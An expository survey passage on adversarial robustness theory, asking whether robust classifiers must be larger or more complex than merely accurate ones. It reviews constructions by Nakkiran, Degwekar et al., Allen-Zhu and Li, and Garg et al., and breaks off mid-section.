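# Whether robust classifiers must be more complex than merely accurate ones

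## What robustness, accuracy and complexity mean here

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Researchers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, meaning how few mistakes it makes on new inputs. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that accurate deep networks still mislabel inputs that someone has deliberately changed so slightly that they look just like ordinary ones. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example, and they call a classifier robust if small deliberate changes do not alter its answer. Robustness has proved much harder to achieve than accuracy. One proposed reason is that a robust classifier may have to be larger or more intricate than an accurate one. Whether that is so depends on how one measures robustness and complexity,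 and the literature has several measures of each.

### Three kinds of loss

Suppose that inputs $x$ and their correct labels $y$ come from a distribution $D$, and let $f$ be the classifier. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, distinguishes three ways of counting its errors. Standard loss is the share of ordinary inputs that $f$ gets wrong:

$$\mathrm{StdLoss}(f)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[f(x)\neq y\big].$$

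Loss under random noise is the share it gets wrong after a random shift $\Delta$, uniform over all shifts that move each coordinate by at most $\varepsilon$:

$$\mathrm{NoisyLoss}_\varepsilon(f)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D,\;\Delta}\big[f(x+\Delta)\neq y\big].$$

Adversarial loss is the share of inputs for which at least one allowed shift produces an error:

$$\mathrm{AdvLoss}_\varepsilon(f)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\text{some }\Delta\text{ with }\|\Delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\text{ gives }f(x+\Delta)\neq y\big].$$

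The adversary knows both $f$ and $x$. It may also leave the input unchanged, so adversarial loss is never below standard loss. Robust accuracy is one minus adversarial loss. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in guarantees, defines it equivalently as the chance that the classifier is right at $x$ and keeps the same label everywhere within $\varepsilon$ of $x$.

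The meaning of the perturbation radius $\varepsilon$ depends on the norm, the rule for measuring the length of a change. The formulas here use the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any one coordinate. Other work uses the $\ell_2$ norm, which is Euclidean distance. In $d$ dimensions, a change of $\varepsilon$ to every coordinate has $\ell_\infty$ length $\varepsilon$ but $\ell_2$ length $\varepsilon\sqrt d$, so a classifier that is robust in one norm may be fragile in the other.

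A classifier's loss can be much lower under random noise than under an adversary, as an example in the plane shows. Half the inputs have the label $+1$ and are spread evenly over a square, with first coordinate between 1 and 2 and second coordinate between 0 and 1. The other half have the label $-1$ and are spread evenly over the mirror-image square, with first coordinate between $-2$ and $-1$. The adversary may move each coordinate by up to 0.1. The classifier predicts the sign of the first coordinate, except inside thin vertical stripes, where it predicts the opposite. Each stripe is 0.001 wide, and one begins at every multiple of 0.1. The stripes cover 1% of each square, so the standard loss is 1%. A random shift lands in a stripe 1% of the time, so the loss under noise is also 1%. But every input lies within 0.05 of a stripe, so the adversary can always move it into one, and the adversarial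 loss is 100%.

The classifier without the stripes has no adversarial loss for any radius below 1, and it is simpler than the one with them. A classifier's fragility alone is therefore not evidence that a robust one must be larger.

Szegedy and colleagues suggested something close to these stripes, in which adversarial inputs might be extremely rare and yet lie near virtually every test case, much as rational numbers lie near every real number. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that nobody had explained why a network would form such pockets, and proposed instead that the boundary between two labels can simply run very close to the data. This explanation would fail in two dimensions, because random noise would often cross a nearby straight boundary, but in high dimensions it rarely does. A random step of length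 $r$ in $d$ dimensions moves only about $r/\sqrt d$ in any one direction, so noise has to be roughly $\sqrt d$ times as long as the adversary's step to cross the same flat boundary. For an image of 10,000 pixels, that factor is about 100. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved a gap of that order for linear classifiers, and *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extends it to noise that is partly random and partly adversarial.

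Fawzi and colleagues also give an example in which robustness takes a richer class of functions than accuracy does. Their images are square, with $d$ pixels, and show one line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. Every pixel in the first class is also brighter by a tiny amount $a$, and every pixel in the second is darker by $a$. A linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly by total brightness, but a change of $\ell_2$ length $a\sqrt d$ is enough to fool it, and no other error-free linear classifier is more robust. A quadratic classifier can respond to the direction of the line. In the four-pixel case they illustrate, an adversary has to alter the line visibly to change the quadratic classifier's answer.

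### Measures of complexity

The parameter count is the number of adjustable numbers in a model, such as the weights of a neural network. Circuit size is the number of elementary logic gates needed to compute a function. Running time, the number of steps an algorithm takes, is closely related to circuit size, since one can unroll an algorithm into a circuit not much larger than its running time. VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, describes a whole class of classifiers. It is the largest $m$ for which members of the class can label some set of $m$ points in all $2^m$ possible ways. Straight lines in the plane have VC dimension 3, because they can split the corners of a triangle in all eight ways but cannot split any four points in all sixteen.

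A lower bound on one measure of complexity need not bound another. Classifiers on the real line that output the sign of $\sin(\theta x)$ have a single parameter, $\theta$, but their VC dimension is infinite, because for any $n$ there are $n$ points on which varying $\theta$ produces every labeling. Conversely, a network of a hundred linear layers with no nonlinearities between them may have millions of parameters, but it can only compute linear functions of its $d$ inputs, so its VC dimension is at most $d+1$. A class that contains just one function has VC dimension 0, even if that function takes exponential time to compute.

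Some of these gaps close for the networks used in practice. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) shows that a class of networks with piecewise linear units, such as ReLUs, has a VC dimension between constant multiples of $WL\log(W/L)$ and $WL\log W$, where $W$ is the number of parameters and $L$ the number of layers. Proving that such a class must have a large VC dimension therefore also proves that it needs many parameters or many layers. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) obtains part of a lower bound on parameters this way, and the rest from the width that the first layer must have. All such arguments are limited because a VC bound concerns a class that can fit every labeling of some set of points, whereas a real task has one labeling, which a small classifier may happen to fit.

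### Slope, margin and a safe radius

Most classifiers compute a score for each label and return the label with the highest score. The margin at an input is the gap between the highest score and the runner-up. If scores change slowly as the input moves, then closing a wide margin takes a large move, and the Lipschitz constant makes this exact. For a score function $F$ it is the smallest number $L$ such that

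$$\|F(x)-F(x')\|\le L\,\|x-x'\|\quad\text{for all inputs }x,x'.$$

The Lipschitz constant $L$ of a function is the steepest rate at which its output can change, so a small $L$ means a smooth function. With two labels, a classifier needs only one score, whose sign decides the label. If the score at $x$ is $m>0$, called the margin, then after a change $\delta$ the score is at least $m-L\|\delta\|$, so the label cannot flip if $\|\delta\|<m/L$.

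With several labels and $\ell_2$ distances the argument is the same except for a factor of $\sqrt2$, because one score can fall while another rises. The safe radius is

$$\frac{\text{margin at }x}{\sqrt2\,L},$$

a result that *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) used to train networks with guarantees and that Brau and colleagues state for general norms. If the top two scores are 3.0 and 1.6 and $L$ is 2, no change of $\ell_2$ length below about 0.49 alters the label. That does not make the label correct. A classifier that is wrong at $x$ stays wrong throughout the safe radius.

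In the striped example, the stripe-free classifier can use the first coordinate as its score. Then $L=1$ and every input has a margin of at least 1, so every input is safe up to radius 1. For the striped version, a continuous score that equals 1 halfway between two stripes on the positive side has to fall to zero within 0.05, which takes a slope of about 20.

The Lipschitz constant $L$ is a property of the score, not of the classifier, whose label jumps at the boundary. Multiplying all the scores by ten changes no labels, and because the margin and $L$ both grow tenfold, the safe radius stays the same too. For this reason von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, regard the Lipschitz constant of a score as uninformative on its own, and work with the average distance from an input to the nearest point with a different label. The guarantee also holds in only one direction.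 $L$ is the steepest slope anywhere, including regions with no data, so a network with a large $L$ may still be robust on the inputs that matter. A theorem that small networks must have large Lipschitz constants therefore does not prove that they have high adversarial loss.

### Existence, size and learning

Asking why robust classifiers are hard to get may mean asking whether one exists for the task, how large the smallest one is, or how much data and computation it takes to find one. The smallest size depends on the task and the kind of classifier, while the data and computation needed also depend on the training procedure. Nakkiran makes this distinction and points out that different explanations for the difficulty can be true at the same time.

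In *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints* (2019, first circulated in 2018), Bubeck, Lee and colleagues listed four possible reasons why all known classifiers were fragile. The same group added a missing case in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (2018). In *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019), Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan restated the full list as five "worlds", for tasks on which ordinary learning is easy.

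| World | Does a robust classifier exist? | Can one run fast? | Do few examples suffice? | Is training fast? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | | | |
| 2 | yes | no | | |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

In World 1, no robust classifier exists. This can happen when two classes lie too close together. If a point of one class is within $2\varepsilon$ of a point of the other, some input is within $\varepsilon$ of both, and no label for that input can be right for both. Bubeck and colleagues doubt that this is the problem for photographs, since people seem to label them robustly with few errors.

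World 2 concerns size, measured by running time. The 2018 paper gives an example that uses a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that no fast test can distinguish from a random one. One class consists of random strings of $n$ bits, and the other consists of the generator's outputs from seeds of $n/2$ bits. There are only $2^{n/2}$ outputs among $2^n$ strings, so a classifier that compares its input with the complete list of outputs is almost never wrong, even if an adversary flips a constant fraction of the bits. But no fast classifier does much better than guessing, even when no bits are flipped. Degwekar and colleagues later constructed tasks that have a fast accurate classifier but no fast robust one.

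In Worlds 3 and 4, a usable robust classifier exists, but finding it is hard. Bubeck and colleagues showed that data can be only a limited obstacle, because if one of $N$ candidate classifiers is sure to be robust, the number of examples needed to pick out a good one grows with $\log N$. But searching through the candidates may take exponential time, which is how a task ends up in World 4. In World 5, nothing in principle prevents us from finding a robust classifier, but we don't yet have the right algorithm.

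These categories are coarse. "Fast" means in polynomial time, so the number of steps is bounded by some fixed power of the input length. A task can belong to World 5 even if its smallest robust classifier has a thousand times as many parameters as its smallest accurate one, which anyone who had to build the classifier would consider a large difference. Much of the dispute over size is about differences of this kind.

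Four arguments support the view that robustness requires a larger classifier. Nakkiran constructs tasks with an easy but fragile shortcut to accuracy, so a robust classifier has to carry out a harder computation. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2022), in *Overparameterization from Computational Constraints*, prove under a standard cryptographic assumption that a small robust classifier can exist while every polynomial-time training procedure must output a larger one. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, argue that fitting $n$ noisy examples in $d$ dimensions smoothly and to below the noise level takes on the order of $nd$ parameters, whereas about $n$ are enough without smoothness. *The Cost of Robustness* considers well-separated classes and derives how many parameters a network needs to label a whole ball around each training point correctly. The opposing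 view is that networks of ordinary size could already be robust, and that the main obstacle is a shortage of training data and good training methods.

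## Tasks on which every robust classifier must be larger

Robust classifiers for a task must be more complex than merely accurate ones if some simple classifier is accurate, no simple classifier is robust, and some complex classifier is robust. Nakkiran adds that the simple classifier should also have low loss under random noise, since trained networks tend to. Nakkiran built two such tasks, one where the gap in complexity between accurate and robust classifiers is slight and another where it is exponential.

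### A weak signal spread over many coordinates

In the milder task, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and each of the $n$ coordinates of the input is a weak, independent hint about it:

$$x_i=\begin{cases}+y&\text{with probability }0.51\\-y&\text{with probability }0.49.\end{cases}$$

The simple classifiers are the linear ones, which return the sign of a weighted sum $\langle w,x\rangle$.

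A single coordinate gives the wrong label 49% of the time, but the sign of the sum of all the coordinates is wrong much less often. Multiplied by the label, each coordinate has a mean of $0.51-0.49=0.02$ and a standard deviation of almost exactly 1. (Nakkiran's text gives the mean as 0.01, an error that changes some thresholds but not the argument.) For $n=10{,}000$, the sum multiplied by the label has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of about 100. The sign is wrong only when this product falls about two standard deviations or more below its mean, so the standard loss is about 2.3%. With 40,000 coordinates, the loss drops to about 3 in 100,000.

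Random noise does little harm. If every coordinate shifts by a random amount of up to 1/2, the shifts mostly cancel and add noise with a standard deviation of only 29 to the sum, which raises the loss to about 2.7%. An adversary with the same radius pushes every coordinate against the label, which moves the sum by 5,000. Even a radius of 0.05 moves the sum by 500, from around 200 to around $-300$, and raises the adversarial loss above 99%.

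Choosing other weights does not rescue the linear classifier. The adversary's best move is to shift each coordinate by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction hurts, which lowers the score $y\langle w,x\rangle$ by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. The average score is at most $0.02\,\|w\|_1$. If $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.02, the classifier therefore survives only on inputs whose score happens to lie far above average, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such luck, gives

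$$1-\mathrm{AdvLoss}_\varepsilon(f_w)\;\le\;\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(\varepsilon-0.02)^2\,\|w\|_1^2}{2\,\|w\|_2^2}\Big)\;\le\;\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(\varepsilon-0.02)^2}{2}\Big).$$

At radius 1/2, every linear classifier has an adversarial loss of at least 11%, whatever its weights and however large $n$ is. The bound is weak for the plain sum, whose loss is essentially 100%.

The classifier becomes robust if it rounds each coordinate to $+1$ or $-1$ before adding. A change smaller than 1 cannot flip the sign of a coordinate, so rounding undoes the adversary's changes. The adversarial loss then equals the standard loss, which is 2.3% for $n=10{,}000$ and shrinks exponentially as $n$ grows.

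But rounding adds only one threshold per coordinate, about as many extra parts as the linear classifier already has weights. Measured by VC dimension, the robust class is no larger, since linear classifiers of rounded inputs and linear classifiers of raw inputs both have VC dimension $n$. The task separates linear from slightly nonlinear classifiers, a difference much more of kind than of size. Nakkiran concedes that the trick depends on the inputs being binary.

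Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues had found the same mechanism a year earlier in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), a study of how much data robustness needs. They used nearly the same distribution, modeled on the MNIST images of handwritten digits, whose pixels are almost all black or white. They proved that linear classifiers need many more examples to be robust on this distribution than to be accurate, and that thresholding removes the difference. On MNIST itself, adding a thresholding layer to an ordinary network brought its robustness at radius 0.1 close to the best then known.

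### Why more coordinates help accuracy and hurt robustness

Suppose a linear classifier adds up only $k$ of the coordinates, with equal weight, and ignores the rest. At radius 1/2 its two losses move in opposite directions as $k$ grows:

| Coordinates used | Standard loss | Adversarial loss at radius 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 49% |
| 9 | 47.5% | 90% |
| 101 | 42% | over 99.99% |
| 1,001 | 26% | essentially 100% |
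| 10,001 | 2.3% | essentially 100% |

With one coordinate, the adversary gains nothing, because a shift of 1/2 cannot change the sign of $\pm1$. With nine, the sum must exceed 4.5 to survive the attack, so at least seven of the nine must agree with the label. In general, averaging over more coordinates makes the score settle near its mean of $0.02k$. This improves accuracy, but it also helps an adversary who can subtract $k/2$, because inputs with very high scores become rarer.

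Nakkiran turned this into an inequality for classifiers whose weights are all 0 or 1. A classifier that uses $k$ coordinates is certainly wrong when all $k$ of them disagree with the label, so its standard loss is at least $0.49^k$. By Hoeffding's inequality, its robust accuracy is at most $\exp(-(\varepsilon-0.02)^2k/2)$. Both quantities shrink exponentially in $k$, so a fixed power of one bounds the other:

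$$\mathrm{AdvLoss}_\varepsilon(f)+\mathrm{StdLoss}(f)^{\gamma}\ge 1,\qquad \gamma=\frac{(\varepsilon-0.02)^2}{2\ln(1/0.49)}.$$

At radius 1/2, $\gamma$ is about 0.16. A classifier with a standard loss of one in a thousand must therefore have an adversarial loss of at least 67%, and one with a standard loss of one in a million at least 89%. The actual adversarial losses, shown in the table, are higher than these lower bounds.

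Practitioners had already seen robust networks lose accuracy, and some researchers had concluded that the loss is unavoidable on certain tasks. This task has a classifier that is both accurate and robust, and the trade-off arises only because that classifier is not linear. Nakkiran suggests that the trade-off seen in practice might have the same cause.

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, placed no limit on the complexity of the classifier and asked how far the one with the least adversarial loss can be from the one with the least standard loss. They measured the distance between the regions of input space that the two classifiers assign to the same label. For small $\varepsilon$, this distance is at most of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ if the ideal boundary may have corners, and of order $\varepsilon$ if it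 is smooth. So in their setting, robustness requires little loss of accuracy when the class of classifiers is rich enough. However, they assume that the inputs have a continuous density, which excludes Nakkiran's task. In the smooth case, the constant in front of $\varepsilon$ also grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, so for images with thousands of pixels the bound may be too loose to be useful unless $\varepsilon$ is tiny.

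### A shortcut that conceals a hard problem

Nakkiran's other task makes the gap exponential. Let $g$ be a function that takes $n$ bits and returns one bit, and suppose that no fast algorithm can predict its value much better than by guessing. The input consists of a random string $z$ of $n$ bits, preceded by one extra coordinate that reveals the answer faintly:

$$x=(\varepsilon\,g(z),\,z),\qquad y=g(z).$$

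The first coordinate is 0 for one label and $\varepsilon$ for the other. A classifier that checks whether this coordinate exceeds $\varepsilon/2$ makes no mistakes, without using $z$.

An adversary with radius $\varepsilon$ can always set the first coordinate to 0. The input is then $(0,z)$, and recovering the label requires computing $g(z)$. If a fast classifier $f$ were right on 60% of inputs after this change, then running $f$ on $(0,z)$ for a random $z$ would predict $g(z)$ correctly 60% of the time. That contradicts the choice of $g$, so no fast classifier has an adversarial loss much below one half.

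A slow classifier can have zero adversarial loss. If $\varepsilon$ is below 1/2, rounding recovers every bit of $z$, and the classifier can then look up $g(z)$ in a table with $2^n$ entries.

The adversary in this argument doesn't need to know anything about the classifier, since it makes the same change whichever classifier it attacks. The change in effect replaces the original task with one that lacks the shortcut, and a robust classifier must do well on both tasks.

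This short version has two flaws. The revealing coordinate stands out from the others, and random noise alone can disrupt it, since a uniform shift of up to $\varepsilon$ carries it across the threshold a quarter of the time. Nakkiran's full version removes both flaws by storing each piece of information in the difference between two numbers. It has $n$ pairs of the form $(a_i,\;a_i+2\varepsilon g(z))$ and $n$ of the form $(b_i,\;b_i+z_i/2)$, where the $a_i$ and $b_i$ are random numbers between 0 and 1 and sums that pass 1 wrap around to 0. Each coordinate on its own is then uniformly random.

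A simple classifier checks whether any pair of the first form has a gap of at least $2\varepsilon$. When $g(z)=1$, random noise leaves such a gap in about half of the pairs, so the chance that none of the $n$ pairs has one is about $2^{-n}$. An adversary can close all of these gaps by moving the two members of every pair toward each other by $\varepsilon$. It cannot change the bits of $z$ this way, because they depend on whether a gap is 0 or 1/2, and the adversary can change a gap by at most $2\varepsilon$, which is less than 1/4 if $\varepsilon$ is below 1/8.

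### Why functions this hard exist

The argument depends on a function $g$ that is $(s,\delta)$-average-case hard. This means that every algorithm that runs in time $s$, even one that uses a different circuit for each input length, gives the wrong value on at least a fraction $\delta$ of inputs. Nakkiran needs $s$ to be exponential in $n$ and $\delta$ to be exponentially close to one half.

Nobody has to exhibit such a function to know that it exists. Claude Shannon showed in 1949 that there are far more functions than small circuits, by an argument that Williams (2018), in *The Hardest Functions and How to Find Them*, sets out in full. A function of $n$ bits assigns 0 or 1 to each of $2^n$ inputs, so there are $2^{2^n}$ functions. In a circuit, each gate takes two earlier signals and applies one of 16 possible operations to them, which allows at most $16(n+S)^2$ choices per gate if there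 are $S$ gates. The number of circuits with $S$ gates is therefore at most

$$\big(16\,(n+S)^2\big)^S .$$

There are about $2^{1.1\text{ trillion}}$ functions of $n=40$ bits, but only about $2^{0.7\text{ trillion}}$ circuits with ten billion gates. Each circuit computes one function, so nearly all of these functions need more than ten billion gates. In general, almost every function of $n$ bits needs on the order of $2^n/n$ gates, and Williams shows that this many are always enough.

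This version of the argument rules out circuits that are right on every input, but a robust classifier only has to be right on most, so the argument must be extended. For a fixed circuit and a random $g$, the two agree on each input with probability one half, independently of the other inputs. The number of agreements is therefore distributed like the number of heads in $2^n$ fair coin tosses, and the chance that they agree on more than a fraction $\tfrac12+\eta$ of inputs is at most $\exp(-2\eta^2 2^n)$. Multiplying this by the number of circuits bounds the chance that any circuit agrees with $g$ on that many inputs.

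For $n=40$ and $\eta=0.01$, the chance that a given circuit is right on more than 51% of inputs for a random $g$ is about $2^{-317\text{ million}}$. There are at most about $2^{243\text{ million}}$ circuits with five million gates, so for almost every $g$, no circuit of that size is right on more than 51% of inputs. The calculation allows $S$ to grow exponentially in $n$ while $\eta$ shrinks exponentially, as Nakkiran's task requires.

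The result therefore depends on no unproved conjecture, which is unusual for a claim that something is hard to compute. A counting argument can prove that hard functions are common without identifying one. For an explicitly described function, the best lower bound proved when Williams wrote was about $3.01n$ gates, or roughly 120 for $n=40$.

The bound is on circuit size and running time, but it also applies to finite-precision neural networks, because they can be unrolled into circuits. A robust network for this task must therefore perform exponentially many operations, and if it uses each weight only once, it must also have exponentially many parameters. The bound does not imply a similar bound on VC dimension.

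### When the adversary can flip bits outright

In Nakkiran's tasks the adversary makes a small change to each coordinate, which rounding can reverse. But if the adversary could flip a few bits of $z$, it could turn $z$ into a different string $z'$ with a different value of $g$, and a classifier could not tell from the input what the original string was. No classifier could then be robust, regardless of its running time.

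Degwekar and colleagues avoid this with an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy to a message so that the receiver can reconstruct it even if some bits arrive wrong. They draw a random string $x$ and a label $b$, and let $c$ equal $g(x)$ if $b=0$ and $1-g(x)$ if $b=1$. The classifier's input is

$$\big(b,\ \mathrm{Encode}(x,c)\big).$$

The first bit is the label, so a classifier can be accurate by reading only that bit. A robust classifier ignores that bit, decodes the rest to get $x$ and $c$, and compares $c$ with $g(x)$. The code encodes the message as $m$ bits, where $m$ is a fixed multiple of $n$, and corrects up to $m/8$ errors. If $m$ is 8,000, the robust classifier withstands any 1,000 flipped bits.

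An adversary only has to set the first bit to 0 to defeat any fast classifier. Suppose a fast classifier still did better than chance after this change. To predict $g(x)$, one could toss a coin to choose $c$, encode $(x,c)$, put a 0 in front and run the classifier. Its output would be a guess at $b$, and so at whether $c$ equals $g(x)$. This would be a fast way to predict $g$, and none exists.

Whoever produces the examples for this task has to compute $g$, which is as hard as classifying them robustly, so it is hard to see how an ordinary process could generate such data. Degwekar and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that one-way permutations exist. A one-way permutation is a rearrangement $h$ of the $n$-bit strings that is easy to compute and hard to reverse. A generator who starts from $x$ can quickly produce both $h(x)$ and a particular bit of information about $x$, but a classifier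 that sees only $h(x)$ cannot feasibly guess that bit. Cryptographers widely believe that one-way permutations exist, but nobody has proved it.

They also describe a task without a planted answer bit, which they consider more natural. One class consists of the codewords of a random linear code, and the other consists of the same codewords with every bit flipped. On clean inputs, solving a system of linear equations tells the classes apart. Once an adversary flips a tenth of the bits at random, the problem becomes decoding a random code, which no known fast algorithm can solve. A slow classifier can still search for the nearest codeword. As with the earlier task, the claim that every fast classifier fails depends on a conjecture, here a strong form of the hardness of "learning parity with noise". Because the flips are random, the accurate classifier in this task is not robust to noise either,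 which makes the task a poorer match for the behavior of trained networks.

With modified ingredients, the same paper builds tasks on which a fast robust classifier exists but no fast procedure can learn it.

### The objection that nature contains no random functions

The argument would have little bearing on real classifiers if it worked only for a random $g$. Nothing like a table of $2^n$ random bits determines what a photograph shows, and people recognize objects robustly even though their brains do not perform exponentially long computations.

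Nakkiran raises this objection first, calling such a task "unlikely to appear in Nature". Nakkiran replies that $g$ only has to be hard for the classifiers currently in use, such as neural networks below a particular size. Degwekar and colleagues say the same of their version, in which any function will do if the smaller class of classifiers cannot predict it and the larger class can compute it.

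The difficulty can be lowered by choosing a $g$ that depends on only 20 of the bits of $z$. By the construction in Williams's notes, a circuit with on the order of $2^{20}/20$ gates, or about 50,000, can compute any such function. By the counting argument, for most such functions, no circuit of 1,000 gates is right on more than 60% of inputs. If $g is one of these hard functions, a single comparison is enough for accuracy, but good robust accuracy needs more than 1,000 gates, and some tens of thousands are enough for perfect robustness. These gate counts rise with the number of bits $g$ depends on.

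The function need not be random either. Barak's *Average Case depth hierarchy for ∧,∨,¬-Boolean circuits* presents a theorem of Rossman, Servedio and Tan about circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates whose depth, the number of layers, is fixed. For every depth $d$, they found a function that a circuit of depth $d$ and moderate size computes exactly, while circuits with one layer fewer barely beat guessing, even if they are far larger. If $g$ is that function and the inputs are already rounded to bits, a robust classifier needs an additional layer or an enormous increase in width. Neural networks are more powerful than these circuits because their units can weigh and add many inputs at once. For circuits made of such units, researchers have proved only much smaller gaps for specific functions.

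So the reply removes the need for an exponential computation, but the proof that a given $g$ is too hard for networks of realistic size still relies mainly on counting. The task must also have a special structure. It must contain a feature that is nearly enough for accuracy but that the adversary can erase, and the problem that remains without this feature must be harder. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, report part of this structure in real data, where directions of small magnitude help ordinary classifiers but not robust ones. This finding leaves open how much harder the remaining problem is, which determines whether a robust classifier must be larger.

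### Sparse signals and small changes in every direction

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, proved a separation on a task that looks less contrived. It uses sparse coding, a common model of images, sound and text in which each input is a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary. An input with $d$ coordinates has the form

$$x=Mz+\xi .$$

The columns of $M$ are $d$ orthogonal patterns, $z$ gives the strength of each, and $\xi$ is noise. Only about $k$ of the $d$ entries of $z$ are nonzero, with $k$ well below $\sqrt d$, and each nonzero entry has magnitude between $1/\sqrt k$ and 1. The label is the sign of $\langle w^*,z\rangle$, where the weights in $w^*$ all have roughly the same magnitude.

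Without noise, a linear classifier can be perfectly accurate by measuring every pattern and summing the results with weights $w^*$. Its score is typically of constant size. But the sum includes the $d-k$ absent patterns, and an adversary can exploit this by adding a small amount of every pattern at once, each with the sign that pushes the score toward the wrong label. These $d$ contributions add up, so a change of $\ell_2$ length on the order of $1/\sqrt d$ reverses the predicted label of most inputs. Allen-Zhu and Li state that no linear classifier does better.

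A classifier is much harder to fool if it sets every measured pattern strength below $1/(2\sqrt k)$ to zero and adds up the rest. To make an absent pattern count, the adversary must then change the input by a length of at least $1/(2\sqrt k)$ along that pattern alone. Changing the $k$ patterns that are present moves the score by at most about $\sqrt k$ times the length of the change. The classifier therefore withstands any change whose $\ell_2$ length is small compared with $1/\sqrt k$, which is the best any classifier can do.

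The paper states its main $\ell_2$ results for sparsity $k=d^{0.36}$, which is about 27 when $d=10{,}000$. Up to constants, the linear classifier then fails at a radius of about 0.01, while the limit for the thresholding classifier is about 0.19.

A two-layer network can do this thresholding with a pair of ReLU units for each pattern. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so subtracting a constant first makes it output zero for weak signals. The linear classifier can merge all the patterns into a single list of $d$ weights, but the network needs about $d$ separate weights for each pattern. The network that Allen-Zhu and Li analyze has somewhat more than $d^2$ weights, but they did not prove that a robust network needs that many.

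For $\ell_\infty$ changes they ruled out a wider range of simple models, including the neural tangent kernel, which keeps a network's randomly initialized features fixed and fits only how to combine them, and any polynomial of constant degree. Both kinds of model have an adversarial loss of about one half or more at a radius of $1/k^{100}$, even with no noise and with each pattern confined to a single coordinate. After adversarial training, the two-layer network withstands a radius of about $1/k^{1.76}$. For illustration, these radii would be $10^{-100}$ and about 0.017 at $k=10$, though the theorem holds for very large $d$, with $k$ a small power of $d$.

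Allen-Zhu and Li take this as support for the view that robustness requires higher complexity. By complexity they mean roughly that low-degree polynomials cannot approximate the function well, which is different from having many parameters. Their theorem covers tangent kernels with any number of features up to a fixed power of $d$, so a kernel with far more parameters than the two-layer network still fails. It cannot filter out weak signals, and adding more features of the same kind doesn't change that.

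Having the right kind of model does not guarantee robustness either. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that, in the setting they studied, a two-layer network large enough to be robust becomes accurate when trained on unperturbed inputs but has almost no robust accuracy, even with unlimited data. Adversarial training makes the same network robust at the same radii. In ordinary training, each unit learns mostly one pattern but also picks up a faint mixture of all the others, with weights on the order of $k/d$. Ordinary inputs contain few patterns and hardly activate this mixture, so ordinary training does not remove it, but an adversary can activate it by adding a little of every pattern. Adversarial training removes the mixture while changing the weights only slightly.

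## When efficient training, not the task, demands a larger model

In Allen-Zhu and Li's setting, a better training procedure was enough to make a network of the same size robust. Garg and colleagues constructed tasks that have a small robust classifier, but no fast training procedure can find it. On these tasks, fast training requires a larger model even to be accurate, and a still larger one to be robust.

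Complexity here means the number of bits in a model's parameters. A training procedure uses $p$ bits if it can output at most $2^p$ different models. Program code that all these models share does not count toward $p$.

### Storing a hidden string

The construction starts from a random string $P$ of $\alpha$ bits. Inputs are random strings $x$ of the same length, and the label is the inner product of the two strings modulo 2:

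$$\langle x,P\rangle = x_1P_1+x_2P_2+\dots+x_\alpha P_\alpha \bmod 2 .$$

Each training example gives one linear equation in the bits of $P$. With slightly more than $\alpha$ examples, a learner can almost always solve for $P$ by Gaussian elimination and then store it.

A model much smaller than $P$ can barely beat random guessing. If it stores half of the bits of $P$, it can compute half of the terms in the sum, but the other terms are as likely to add up to an odd number as to an even one. No other summary of $P$ does meaningfully better. Suppose that $P$ has 1,000 bits and the model has 500. With probability at least $1-2^{-250}$, someone who reads the model has at most a $2^{-250}$ chance of guessing all of $P$. The leftover hash lemma, a standard result about extracting randomness, then implies that no classifier based on the model predicts the label of a new input with probability above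 $\tfrac12+2^{-125}$.

So far, computing power makes no difference, because even a learner with unlimited time needs about $\alpha$ bits.

### A short description that training cannot find

Suppose a pseudorandom generator $f$ produces $P$ from a seed $s$ of only $\lambda$ bits, so that $P=f(s)$. If one-way functions exist, cryptographers can use any of them to build a generator whose output is longer than its seed by any polynomial factor, so $\alpha$ could be $\lambda^{5}$. One-way functions are like one-way permutations, except that several inputs may share an output.

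A learner with unlimited time can try all $2^\lambda$ seeds and store the one that fits the examples, which takes $\lambda$ bits instead of $\alpha$. The search is slow, but the resulting classifier runs in polynomial time because it only has to expand the seed and compute an inner product.

A fast learner cannot exploit the short description. If one could produce accurate models of at most $\alpha/2$ bits, we could use it to test whether a string $P$ is truly random or came from the generator. We would make up inputs, label them with $P$, train a model on them and check it on new inputs. The model would be accurate if $P$ came from the generator, but a model this small would be wrong nearly half the time if $P$ were truly random. This test would run in polynomial time, and by definition no polynomial-time test can distinguish a pseudorandom generator's output from truly random strings.

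Compressing a large model after training doesn't avoid the bound either, because training followed by fast pruning is itself a fast training procedure.

### A second string that only robustness requires

To make robustness more expensive than accuracy, Garg and colleagues add a second hidden string $Q$. An input now contains a random message $m$ twice, once in plain form and once in an error-correcting code with $Q$ added as a mask:

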